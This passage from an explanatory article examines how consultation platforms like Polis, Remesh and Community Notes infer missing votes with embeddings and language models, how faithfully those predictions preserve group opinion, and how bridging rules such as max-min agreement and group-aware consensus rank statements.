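or the number of cells in the finished matrix for each vote cast. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 statements and 10 votes each, the matrix has a million cells and people have cast 10,000 votes, so each vote yields 100 cells. Doubling both the raters and the statements makes four million cells, but only 20,000 votes, and the ratio rises to 200. Konya and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that efficiency "grows boundlessly".

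Efficiency grows partly because of how it is defined. If each person casts v votes, then n = Nv, and the ratio simplifies to K / v, which doesn't depend on the number of raters. Efficiency doubles in the example because there are twice as many statements and everyone still casts ten votes. The formula also doesn't measure whether the predictions are right, so filling the blank cells by coin toss would give the same 100 cells per vote.

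The main finding, if it holds, is that ten votes per person remain enough as a consultation adds statements. That is plausible when the new statements are about the same few disagreements. Once a model has estimated where Hana stands on strictness about phones, it can predict her vote on the thousandth statement about phones as well as on the tenth. But if the new statements also cover taxes and immigration, the model needs new factors, and her votes on phones may contain little information about them. Ten votes are too few to estimate her position on twenty factors.

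The evidence is mixed on how many votes a model needs from each person. Lequeu and colleagues report that the original tests of STUMP found no gain in accuracy beyond five votes per person. They repeated the test on three consultations, giving the models 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 votes from each participant, or all of them, and balanced accuracy kept improving as votes were added. The results probably differ because a few votes, together with a statement's general popularity, are enough to predict how most people vote. Predicting when somebody will differ from the majority takes more votes, and doing it well raises ordinary accuracy only a little.

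*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) describes another demanding test. A random sample of participants already gives a rough idea of how the whole group ranks policy proposals, so a language model trained on that sample is useful only if adding its predictions brings the ranking closer to the whole group's than the sample alone does. A model could pass an accuracy test without improving the ranking.

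### Asking a language model

A developer can also skip the training and describe the person to a language model. Lequeu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, a list of the statements a participant had supported and opposed, then asked whether the participant would approve of a new one. They took whichever answer, 1 or 0, the model gave the higher probability. For Hana, the prompt would list her three votes and ask whether she would approve of the statement that there is no need to wait until fourteen. A capable model would probably get this right, because it can use both the words "no need" and her other votes.

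The prompt can contain more than votes. Revel and Pénigaud describe how *Generative Social Choice*, a method for finding a set of statements that represents a group, gives the model a participant's survey answers and some of their earlier ratings. The researchers then use the probability the model assigns to each possible rating of a new statement, not just the most likely rating. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* calls these predictions well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the votes given a 70% chance of being "agree" turn out to be "agree".

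Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts consensus statements for groups, uses a person's written opinion to predict how much they would favor each draft. The reward model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* works similarly. The Habermas Machine learned from participants' rankings of statements on other issues, so it can make predictions for a person who hasn't voted on anything related to the current question.

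Prompting takes far more computation than multiplying a few numbers, because the language model has to process the person's history again for every blank cell. The European consultation would require about 250 million predictions, which would take about a month at 100 per second. Lequeu and colleagues therefore tested this method on only three smaller consultations.

A language model's prediction is also harder to inspect. An analyst can look at the statements at either end of a latent factor and judge what it represents, as Steiner did with duty and pleasure. Revel and Pénigaud call the inference in *Generative Social Choice* and the Habermas Machine uninterpretable. A participant who objects to a predicted vote could ask the language model for an explanation, but that explanation might not describe how the model made the prediction.

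### Similar words, opposite views

STUMP and the nearest-statement method both depend on embeddings, and developers usually train embedding models for search and for matching texts on the same topic. Opposing statements about abortion share many words and belong together in search results, but their embeddings should be far apart for predicting votes.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) measures how often this causes errors in 11 datasets: five Polis conversations, three Remesh dialogues, and three surveys from the *Generative Social Choice* project, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements in total. The basic test compares something a participant wrote with two statements, one the participant rated higher than the other. An embedding passes if the participant's own text is closer to the higher-rated statement. Guessing would succeed half the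 time, and four widely used embedding models scored between 57.8% and 65.2% on average.

Ordinary embeddings carry some information about preferences. On the Polis and Remesh data, people approved of the closest fifth of statements to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant fifth. This may be because the embeddings capture people's positions, or because they capture vocabulary and people on the same side tend to use the same phrases.

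To tell these apart, Blair and colleagues built 875 "hard triplets", each consisting of a participant's text and two rewrites by GPT-4o, one that kept the opinion but changed the words and one that reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. One participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The reversed version, which replaced "legal" with "illegal" and "no place" with "a place", had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, higher than the 0.82 for a paraphrase asking for secular legislation.

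The best embedding model, Sentence-T5-XL, chose the version with the same opinion 48.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The others scored 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3%. The lowest-scoring model picked the opposite opinion about 94% of the time because it consistently followed the wording.

The scores show that much of embeddings' apparent ability to capture preferences depends on people with similar opinions also writing alike. They don't measure how often embeddings go wrong in a real consultation, because the researchers designed these triplets to be misleading.

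### Retraining the embeddings

Blair and colleagues then used hard triplets for training. They collected 2,000 political and social issues, had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, and had GPT-4o write the two rewrites of each opinion. Training moves each opinion closer to the rewrite that shares its position and away from the one that shares its words, using the Bradley–Terry formula with similarities in place of scores. None of the text came from the 11 datasets, so any improvement on them would have to come from something general about how opinions relate to wording.

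A theorem in the same work explains why this should help. When an embedding compares two statements with a person's own text, the difference in similarity splits into a part due to position, Δ_S, and a part due to everything else, such as wording and style, Δ_T. An ordinary comparison adds them with equal weight. Now give the second part an adjustable weight λ:

Δ_S + λΔ_T

In hard triplets, Δ_T on average favours the wrong statement. Blair and colleagues proved that the average Bradley–Terry loss is then lower for any 0 ≤ λ < 1 than for λ = 1. Training on such triplets therefore rewards a model for relying less on wording. But with enough training, λ would become negative, and the model would start to score statements higher just for being worded differently from the person's own. The researchers stopped training early to avoid this.

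These are the percentages of triplets that each model ordered correctly before and after retraining:

| Embedding model | Real votes, before | Real votes, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

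Retraining helps much more on hard triplets than on real votes, where the gains range from 0.8 to 3.4 points. Statements that nearly copy someone's words while reversing the meaning are presumably rare in real consultations, so getting them right doesn't change the average much. Even after retraining, two of the models still match statements by wording more often than by opinion.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The retrained Sentence-T5-XL was the best of 25 embedding models on 8 of the 11 datasets, and retraining raised its score on the Polis conversation about Brexit from 56.4% to 68.4%. But its score fell from 69.2% to 61.9% on universal basic income, and from 69.7% to 65.9% on the survey about personalizing chatbots. An organiser with votes from the current consultation should check whether the retrained embedding predicts them better before switching to it.

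### Distance from an ideal point

If a platform already has votes on a topic, it can leave the embedding model unchanged and learn which parts of the embedding matter for that topic. Blair and colleagues used an ideal-point model, which assumes that each person has a preferred position and likes a statement less the further it is from there. Political scientists use the same idea to place legislators by their voting records. With a for the embedding of the person's own text, x for that of a statement, and L for a learned projection, the utility is

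U = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

that is, minus the squared distance between the two after projection. L does much the same job as W in STUMP. The researchers trained it separately for each dataset and let it keep 20 dimensions, since accuracy stopped improving beyond that.

The projection reached 77.6% on real votes, against 68.6% for the retrained embedding. It also scored 81.1% on the hard triplets, although it had never been trained on any. The original Sentence-T5-XL embedding must therefore already have contained the information about people's positions. An ordinary similarity score obscures this information by mixing it with information about wording, but a simple projection can recover it.

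The projection doesn't need many votes either. It overtook the retrained embedding after about 50 triplets. A rater who liked five statements and disliked five others provides 25 triplets, one for each pair of a liked and a disliked statement.

Replacing STUMP's inner product with distance matters when a statement is too extreme. Suppose a parent is at 1 on a scale of strictness, and two statements are at 1 ("an hour of phone time a day") and 3 ("no phones before eighteen"). The inner products are 1 and 3, so an inner-product model predicts that the parent prefers the ban. The squared distances are 0 and 4, so the ideal-point model predicts the hour a day, which is more believable. On real votes, the two rules performed almost equally well, with 77.9% for the inner product and 77.6% for distance. On hard triplets, distance did better, with 81.1% compared to 73.3%. Blair and colleagues suggest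 that the distance formula may also capture something about a statement's quality. A more flexible, nonlinear projection did worse on both tests, probably because it fitted accidental features of the training votes.

These percentages aren't comparable with STUMP's 75–80%, which is for predicting whether a person agrees with a single statement. The triplets, like pair choices, test only order. Blair and colleagues didn't test whether a given distance means the same thing for different people, so a platform would still need agreement votes to report the percentage who agree.

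Unlike STUMP, the ideal-point model can place a person who has written something but never voted. But it has difficulty placing people who vote without writing, and they are common on Polis. Lequeu and colleagues count 2,031 raters in the Bowling Green conversation alone, more than the number of participants in all 11 of Blair and colleagues' datasets combined.

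## Do predicted votes preserve what the population thinks?

The organiser of a consultation wants to know which statements most people support, which ones divide them, and who is on each side, but rarely needs to know how any one person would vote. A model can predict most individual votes correctly and still get these overall results wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 parents support banning phones before the age of eighteen. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents counts 80 supporters and 180 opponents as supporters, so it estimates support at 26% instead of 10%. A model that predicts support less often, and correctly classifies 50% of the supporters and 98% of the opponents, estimates it at 7%. The second model has lower balanced accuracy (74% against 80%), but its estimate is much closer to the truth. However, it misses half of the supporters, so it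 is little use for identifying them.

For popular statements, the error goes in the opposite direction. If 80% of parents agree with a statement, and a model correctly predicts the votes of 80% of those who agree and 80% of those who disagree, its predicted votes will show 68% agreement. Equal error rates on both sides pull every total towards 50%, which makes fringe statements look more popular and consensus statements look more contested.

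### Fourteen consultations

Lequeu and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether vote inference preserves such results. They used seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, an international platform for citizen consultations. The Make.org data are new and include more than a million votes from almost 90,000 participants. They cover taxation in Germany, healthcare and foreign digital interference in France, and the future of Europe, the last in 22 languages.

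Lequeu and colleagues tested collaborative filtering, the nearest-statement method, latent factors learned from votes alone, STUMP (which computes a statement's factors from its text), a graph neural network and the language model Qwen3-8B, which they ran on three consultations. The methods that need embeddings used either the multilingual model LaBSE or the Sentence-T5-XL model that Blair and colleagues retrained on preferences. They didn't test Polis's method of filling blanks with averages.

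For each consultation, they randomly split the votes into 70% for training, 15% for choosing between versions of a model and 15% for the final test. They chose the version with the highest balanced accuracy. As the phone-ban example shows, choosing this way can favour a model with worse totals, so it may have contributed to the distortions they found.

### Measuring distortion

The approval-rate hit ratio concerns totals. For each statement t, let AR(t) be the share of real votes that are "agree", and AR′(t) the share after the model has filled the blanks. Lequeu and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval from the real votes and checked whether AR′(t) fell inside it:

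hit ratio = statements with AR′(t) inside the interval / all statements

If 14 of 20 real votes are "agree", the 95% interval for the share of the population that agrees runs from 48% to 85%. With 140 of 200, it runs from 63% to 76%. A perfectly completed matrix should score about 0.95, because a 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time.

Consensus distortion concerns groups, such as age groups or political camps. For a group c and a statement t, the error is

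Δ(c, t) = |AR′(t, c) − AR(t, c)|

and the statement's consensus distortion is the largest error for any group. If a model is off by 5 points for young people, 10 for the middle-aged and 30 for the old, the distortion is 30 points. Lequeu and colleagues take the largest error because misjudging one group is enough to create a false consensus or hide a real one. They then average over statements.

Community stability measures whether people who vote alike, whatever their age or politics, are still grouped together after inference. The researchers clustered participants with at least ten votes before and after inference, using the same number of clusters each time. The score is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

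Tests of fairness usually check something else, which is whether a model's error rates are the same for every group. Lequeu and colleagues explain with an example why this isn't enough. Two groups hold opposite views on two statements, and a model predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups. If the groups are the same size and unanimous, the figures are:

| | Group A | Group B | Everybody |
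|---|---|---|---|
| Real support for statement 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Real support for statement 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Predicted support for either statement | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model mispredicts the votes of half of each group, so its error rates are equal and it passes the fairness test. Its overall totals are exactly right, so it also passes on the hit ratio. But its predictions erase the main disagreement in the consultation by making two opposed groups look identical. Consensus distortion is 50 points on both statements, which reveals the problem.

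### Accuracy is a poor guide

Balanced accuracy barely predicted the other scores. Across all pairs of model and consultation, it accounted for 5% of the variation (R²) in the hit ratio, 13% in consensus distortion between political groups and 14% in community stability. The graph neural network had the highest balanced accuracy but came fifth on the hit ratio and community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. The nearest-statement method did well on the hit ratio and consensus distortion, but it had limited accuracy and the lowest community stability.

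The STUMP variants offered the best compromise, but no model was good enough on any of the three new measures. None scored above 0.95 on the hit ratio in any of the 14 consultations. The best average for community stability was about 0.23. Latent factors learned from votes alone had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 points, which is enough to make 60% support within a group look like 38%.

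More votes would solve only part of the problem. When Lequeu and colleagues varied the number of votes per participant, consensus distortion and accuracy for the worst-served group improved with every increase, but the hit ratio and community stability hardly changed. They conclude that several of the weaknesses come from the models themselves rather than a shortage of votes. They also found that the models served some languages in the European consultation better than others.

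### How much the test can show

Nobody knows how the participants would have voted on the statements they never saw, so Lequeu and colleagues used held-out votes in place of the full matrix. In the European consultation, about 134,000 held-out votes stand in for some 237 million missing ones. The held-out votes may differ systematically from the missing votes, because most of them come from active participants, while people who voted little have the most missing votes.

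A related weakness of the hit ratio is that it relies on the real votes on a statement being a fair sample. They often aren't, which is one reason to infer votes. In the earlier example of the two age groups, the tally showed 75% support when true support was 50%. With 200 votes cast, the interval runs from 69% to 80%, so a model that corrects the imbalance perfectly counts as a miss, while filling every blank with the average counts as a hit.

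The figure of 21.7 points is an average of the error for each statement's worst group, so the typical error is smaller. It comes from the three consultations with demographic data. Two of these, both from Remesh, had less than one test vote per statement on average, and when a group has a single test vote, one wrong prediction counts as an error of 100 points. The researchers excluded some statements from the average, which may have removed the cases with the fewest votes, but the figure is probably still inflated. The German tax debate had nearly 100 test votes per statement, so it is a sounder basis for this measure.

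Community stability depends on clusters that the researchers found in very sparse votes. If those clusters were partly accidental, even a perfect model would break them up.

The test also left out pair-choice votes, so Remesh's own model, which learns from both kinds of vote, may do better than the simplified STUMP. The weak link between accuracy and faithfulness is the more certain finding because simple arithmetic predicts it. The exact size of the distortion on a working platform remains uncertain.

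### Would a larger language model do better?

Qwen3-8B is small by 2026 standards, so it is a poor guide to what language models can do. Researchers have tested larger models on a related task, in which the model reads a short description of a survey respondent and answers as that person would.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans. They then compared how much the models' answers and the people's answers varied among members of the same party. Qwen3.8-27B produced 83% to 91% of the human variation, depending on the survey, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B produced 56% to 63%. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, produced 41%. The models also made the gap between Democrats and Republicans 1.4 to 2.2 times its real size. GPT-6.1-Sol's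 result isn't quite comparable with the others, because it took only one of the three surveys and answered all the questions at once, which may have pushed its answers toward the party line.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the same exaggeration between groups. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. In a consultation, a model with errors like these would make the population look like a few uniform groups, for example by predicting that a Republican who wants a stricter climate policy would vote like a typical Republican.

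Scoring models on accuracy encourages predictions that vary less than people's answers do. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested models on answers to the World Values Survey from twelve countries. Always predicting a country's most common answer would be right 63% of the time, but the predictions would have no spread. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on other questions from the survey, was right 58% of the time and kept half of the spread in people's answers. It kept 11% for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries.

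Ziaei also found that an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost variation in its answers when it was trained to follow instructions. Before any training as an assistant, its answers varied 1.22 times as much as people's. Instruction training cut this ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than a point.

Not every model reduces the variance of opinion, however. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. GPT-5.4-mini kept about a quarter of the real variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 164% of the real variance on vaccine safety, because it put 34% of people in the "disagree" categories when the true figure was 4%. An ordinary statistical model with the same information kept 71%. Huang and Lee also found that a more formal prompt brought Claude's answers closer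 to individuals' answers about federal oversight of vaccines, but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. Lequeu and colleagues found the same conflict between accuracy and faithfulness.

Newer models haven't reliably done better. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 47 language models on a survey of Lithuanian employees about their work. The newest release matched the human data clearly worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly better in none.

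All these models worked from profiles, whereas vote inference uses a person's own votes, which should be more informative. The closest test is in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 500 respondents at a time from American opinion surveys, hid half of the answers to one question and had language models fill them in. The models could see up to 100 similar people who had answered. They then estimated how strongly the opinion was linked to political ideology and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the correct value.

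When answers were missing at random and the models were given 100 examples, the interval contained the true value 91% of the time for gpt-oss-120b and 84% for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without examples, the figures were 76% and 64%. Models did better when given information about similar people, but an established statistical method reached 96% with a small fraction of the computing. Holtdirk and colleagues hid only half of one column, so their task was much easier than filling in a consultation that is 99% blank.

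More information about each person doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied simulated versions of real people, each built from more than 500 of that person's answers. In reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies, the simulations could reproduce average results but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Many of the tasks had no obvious connection to the person's answers, though, whereas earlier votes in a consultation are usually related to the votes being predicted. Settling how much this helps would require rerunning Lequeu and colleagues' test with a frontier model.

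### What a platform can do

Some of the distortion may come from rounding. Lequeu and colleagues define the completed matrix as containing only +1 and −1. If a model gives each of 1,000 parents a 60% chance of agreeing, rounding produces 100% approval, while averaging the probabilities gives 60%. Rounding could explain why models miss the interval even in the Remesh consultations, where a statement has about six real votes and the interval is very wide.

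Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the effect of rounding on 14 models that return a probability for every possible answer. Averaged probabilities were 0.04 to 0.16 from the human answers, and rounded answers were 0.22 to 0.41 away, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. Drawing each answer at random from the probabilities also brought the distributions close, but it weakened the correlations between answers, by more than half in half of the models. A platform could therefore use probabilities for its totals, but random draws would make groups of people who vote alike harder to distinguish.

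A platform can also choose not to predict missing votes where it has enough real ones. Statements in the European consultation have about 200 votes each on average, enough for a margin of error of six or seven points if the voters are representative. Weighting the votes by age or region can correct known imbalances without assigning anyone a vote they didn't cast. Using only real votes doesn't work for the consultation on US campus protests, which has six votes per statement. If four of the six agree, the 95% interval for the share of people who agree runs from 30% to 90%.

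A platform that uses predicted votes should report how uncertain they are. Survey statisticians use multiple imputation, which fills in missing answers several times with different plausible values and widens the margin of error according to how much the results vary. *Community Notes by X* describes a similar check, in which the system refits its model several times with extra extreme ratings added. If a note's score changes a lot, the platform shouldn't be confident in it. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* also calls for openness about which votes are predictions, because participants may otherwise feel that a machine has replaced them.

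Bang and colleagues restored some of the missing variety by giving each simulated person a random set of values and departures from their party's positions. This method may help a researcher who needs a realistic simulated population. It is unsuitable for a consultation, where each row of votes belongs to a real person and the platform would be assigning them invented opinions.

A stronger remedy is to correct the predictions with fresh votes from a random sample. The technique, prediction-powered inference, calculates

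estimate = average prediction for everybody + average of (real vote − predicted vote) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of 2,000 parents support a statement. The platform asks a random 200 of them. The model predicted 62% support in this group, but 70% agree. Adding the 8-point difference to the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 68%.

This removes the model's average error, but it reduces the number of real votes needed only if the model predicts individuals well. The 200 real votes alone have a standard error of 3.2 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points if the model gets 90% of the sampled votes right, 3.1 points at 80% and 3.8 points at 70%. At the 70–80% accuracy usual for vote inference, the platform would do about as well using only the 200 real votes. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in practice that neither newer models nor more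 information about each person reliably reduced the number of human answers needed.

A platform can collect 200 random votes on each statement in a shortlist, but not on each of several thousand statements. In the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, Konya and colleagues used predicted votes only to find promising statements, which a language model then rewrote and people from each side reviewed. Finally, all participants voted on all the finished statements. Every published statement had the support of at least 84% of participants in each of three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. These percentages come from actual votes, so prediction errors can't have inflated them.

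Another design avoids prediction by having each person vote on every opinion in a small group. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses data from an online assembly that did this with groups of four or five. The researchers had compared methods of selecting representative opinions on Remesh data with predicted votes, and they got the same result with the assembly's complete votes. Some conclusions evidently hold even when votes are predicted. But only a few people in the assembly voted on each opinion, so the data can't show how the whole population would vote on it.

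A final vote can correct the model when it overestimates a statement's support, but not when it underestimates support and the statement is left off the ballot. Konya and colleagues recognised this risk. Their main rule selected statements by their lowest predicted agreement in any demographic group, so one wrong prediction about a small group could eliminate a statement that both sides would have accepted. They therefore added statements chosen mainly by their general appeal in the Community Notes model, which doesn't use demographic groups. A platform could also reserve a few places on the final ballot for statements drawn at random from those the model rejected. If any of them won broad support, the organisers would know that the model had been excluding statements that people agree on.

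## How are many people's votes combined into a ranking?

Deciding which statement should win requires a rule for turning votes into scores, even when every rater has voted on every statement. Every such rule involves a judgment about when a majority may override a minority.

Suppose 1,000 parents vote on statements about phones in schools. Group A has 700 members, group B has 300, and the two usually disagree. The table shows the share of each group that agrees with each statement and the statement's score under three rules.

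| Statement | Group A | Group B | Average approval | Lowest group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban phones all day | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 2. Ban phones only during lessons | 70% | 60% | 67% | 60% | 0.42 |
| 3. Leave the decision to parents | 10% | 95% | 35.5% | 10% | 0.095 |

Average approval picks statement 1, and the other two rules pick statement 2. If w_g is group g's share of the population and a_g(s) is the share of that group that agrees with statement s, then

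average(s) = Σ_g w_g · a_g(s)

Everyone counts equally, so the group labels make no difference. Statement 1 wins because 725 of the 1,000 parents (72.5%) agree with it. Remesh also reports the percentage of people who agree with each statement.

Choosing a whole list of comments by average approval can leave out the views of a large minority. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues give an example in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), where 51% of a population agree with one set of comments and 49% with another. A list of the most popular comments would contain only comments from the first set.

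### Bridging

Bridging rules reward a statement for winning support from groups that usually disagree. The simplest is max-min agreement, which Konya and colleagues used in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues:

minimum(s) = min_g a_g(s)

Only the least satisfied group affects the score. If group A's approval of statement 1 fell from 95% to 25%, the score would still be 20%. A group can be a single person. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) uses a language model to search for wording that raises the agreement of the least satisfied person. This method did better on that measure than the Habermas Machine.

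Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates instead, a score known as group-aware or group-informed consensus:

GAC(s) = Π_g a_g(s)

Polis estimates each rate as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the platform. A group that hasn't voted on a statement counts as 50% in favour, and a group with three votes, all "agree", counts as 80%. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this score in *Collective Constitutional AI* to rank rules that members of the public had proposed for a chatbot. There were two groups, and the median score was 0.70, equivalent to about 84% agreement in each.

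The product gives members of a small group extra influence. One more supporter in group B would raise statement 1's score eleven times as much as one more supporter in group A, partly because B is smaller and partly because A already approves.

Max-min agreement and the product can disagree, because the first favours equal rates of support across groups and the second favours equal numbers of supporters. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement with 60 supporters. The minimum is highest when 42 supporters come from the large group and 18 from the small one, so that 60% of each group approves. The product is highest when 30 come from each group, which is 43% of the large group and all of the small one. This gives a product of 0.43, compared with 0.36 when both groups approve at 60%.

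Blair and colleagues also describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum:

M_p(s) = (w_A · a_A(s)^p + w_B · a_B(s)^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is average approval. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lower of the two rates. For the three statements about phones, the winner changes from statement 1 to statement 2 at about p = 0.52. By setting p, an organiser decides how much majority support to give up for more minority support.

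Another compromise weights each group by the square root of its size. *Community by Design* (2025) calls Polis's product "largely ad hoc" and mentions that the grant-funding system Gitcoin has used a rule of this kind. Among the parents, square-root weighting gives group A 60% of the weight instead of 70%, and statement 2 wins by 66.0% to 65.3%.

### Choosing the groups

On Remesh, organisers usually specify the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Polis finds groups from the votes by applying k-means to its two-dimensional map of opinion. For a given number of groups, k, the program places k centres on the map and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its participants, reassigns everyone, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Huang and colleagues got two groups this way, with 708 and 386 participants.

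The choice of groups can change the winner even if the votes stay the same. Suppose the organisers of the phone consultation divide parents into mothers and fathers, and each group contains the same 70:30 mixture of A and B. Every statement then has the same approval among mothers as among fathers, so both bridging rules rank the statements as the average does, and statement 1 wins.

Now suppose the organisers keep group B but split group A into 600 parents and a faction of 100. Statement 1 gets 95% approval from both parts of A. Statement 2 gets 80% from the larger part and 10% from the faction, so its approval across A is still 70%. But its minimum approval across the groups falls to 10%, and its product falls to 0.048. Statement 1 now wins under both bridging rules, with a minimum of 20% and a product of 0.18, even though only 20% of group B agrees with it.

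The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its score can vary a lot depending on the groups. Blair and colleagues object to relying on one division, because a population usually has several. They suggest letting every statement define its own division, between the people who approve of it and the people who don't. A platform would then calculate a statement's bridging score across each of these divisions and average the results.

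For the score across one division, one of their two proposals is

4 · w(1 − w) · a₁ · a₂

where w is the share of people on one side, and a₁ and a₂ are the two sides' approval rates for x. Averaged over all the divisions, this turns out to be proportional to a simpler quantity. Take every pair of people who both approve of x, find the share of statements on which the two disagree, and add up these shares. A statement scores well if its supporters agree on little else. The factor w(1 − w) also limits the influence of small factions, since a division of 97% against 3% can contribute at most 0.12, compared with 1 for an even division. Blair and colleagues found that their rankings changed much less than Polis's when votes were missing.

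### The Community Notes intercept

Community Notes places raters on a scale instead of dividing them into separate groups. It scores each statement by its intercept, i_s in the model introduced earlier. The intercept is the support that remains after the model accounts for the general tendency to agree (μ), each rater's own tendency to agree (i_p) and the match between the rater's position and the statement's (f_p · f_s).

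If "agree" counts as +1 and "disagree" as −1, group A's average vote on statement 1 is +0.90 and group B's is −0.60. Suppose the model puts everyone in A at +1 on the scale and everyone in B at −1, and μ and i_p are zero. Statement 1's intercept is then 0.15, midway between the two averages. Statement 2's intercept is 0.30 and statement 3's is 0.05, so statement 2 ranks first again.

This result depends on where the scale has its zero. If zero were at the average participant, who is closer to A, the intercept would equal the average vote, and statement 1 would rank above statement 2, with 0.45 against 0.34. The fitting procedure's penalty on large parameter values indirectly determines where zero falls, and so how much weight the minority gets, without anyone explicitly choosing that weight.

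As a safeguard in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, Konya and colleagues selected statements by how close the pair (f_s, i_s) was to (0, 2), so a statement ranked lower if it leaned to either side. Under this rule, statement 2 is the closest for both positions of the zero, although its lead is small when zero is at the average participant.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed another rule, called maximum equal approval, for chatbot answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides.

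Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned it into a two-step calculation. The first step discards any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap:

minimise |a_A(s) − a_B(s)|

None of the three phone statements drops out at the first step. Their gaps are 75, 10 and 85 points, so statement 2 wins.

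If approval can vary continuously, the frontier has a single point where the two sides are equal, and this rule and max-min agreement both choose it. With a short list of candidates, the two rules can choose different statements. Suppose the parents also vote on a fourth statement, which gets 52% in group A and 61% in group B. It stays on the frontier because its approval in group B is one point higher than statement 2's. Its gap is 9 points, so this rule chooses it, even though its approval in group A is 18 points lower than statement 2's. Stray and colleagues recognise that different measures of balance can pick different answers, but found that the choice made little difference in their data.

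In the study, 7,434 people rated AI answers on 20 divisive American issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side reached maximum equal approval most often, and the sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 points on average. People rated these balanced answers less than 10% lower than answers that took their own side. But people were rating answers, which can describe both a full ban and no ban, while a school setting a policy has to choose.

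### Bland winners

Statement 2 is the bridging winner, but it isn't the most popular statement in either group. Polis's score is based on the assumption that an opinion is representative if distinct clusters of people are likely to approve of it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the "bridging hypothesis". Critics reply that everybody may be able to tolerate such an opinion because it has very little content.

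Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested one version of this objection, that vague statements bridge better because each side can read them its own way. They measured a policy's vagueness by how much raters disagreed about whether it permits or prohibits particular cases. Language models wrote the cases and served as the raters. In four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, they found no stable tendency for vaguer statements to have higher minimum approval across the two opinion groups.

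They also looked at statements that the Habermas Machine had written for small British groups with members on both sides of an issue. Fewer people chose "strongly agree" for the vaguer statements, and more chose "slightly agree" or a neutral answer. The share who disagreed was nearly the same. Vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

This is useful but not strong evidence against the objection. The simulated raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human raters' scores on 20 policies about campus speech, and nobody checked them against human raters on the Polis or Habermas Machine statements. A statement can also be bland without being vague. "Phones should be silent during exams" is clear, and nearly every parent would agree with it, but it does nothing to resolve the dispute. None of the bridging rules would penalize it, because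 they measure who agrees, not whether the statement matters.

### A small group's veto

Under max-min agreement, a statement that one group unanimously rejects scores zero, even if everyone else supports it. The product has almost the same effect. The Computational Democracy Project says the rule is meant to do this, to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Group B can never outvote group A, so it could lose every decision under average approval. A bridging rule requires A to find something that B can accept.

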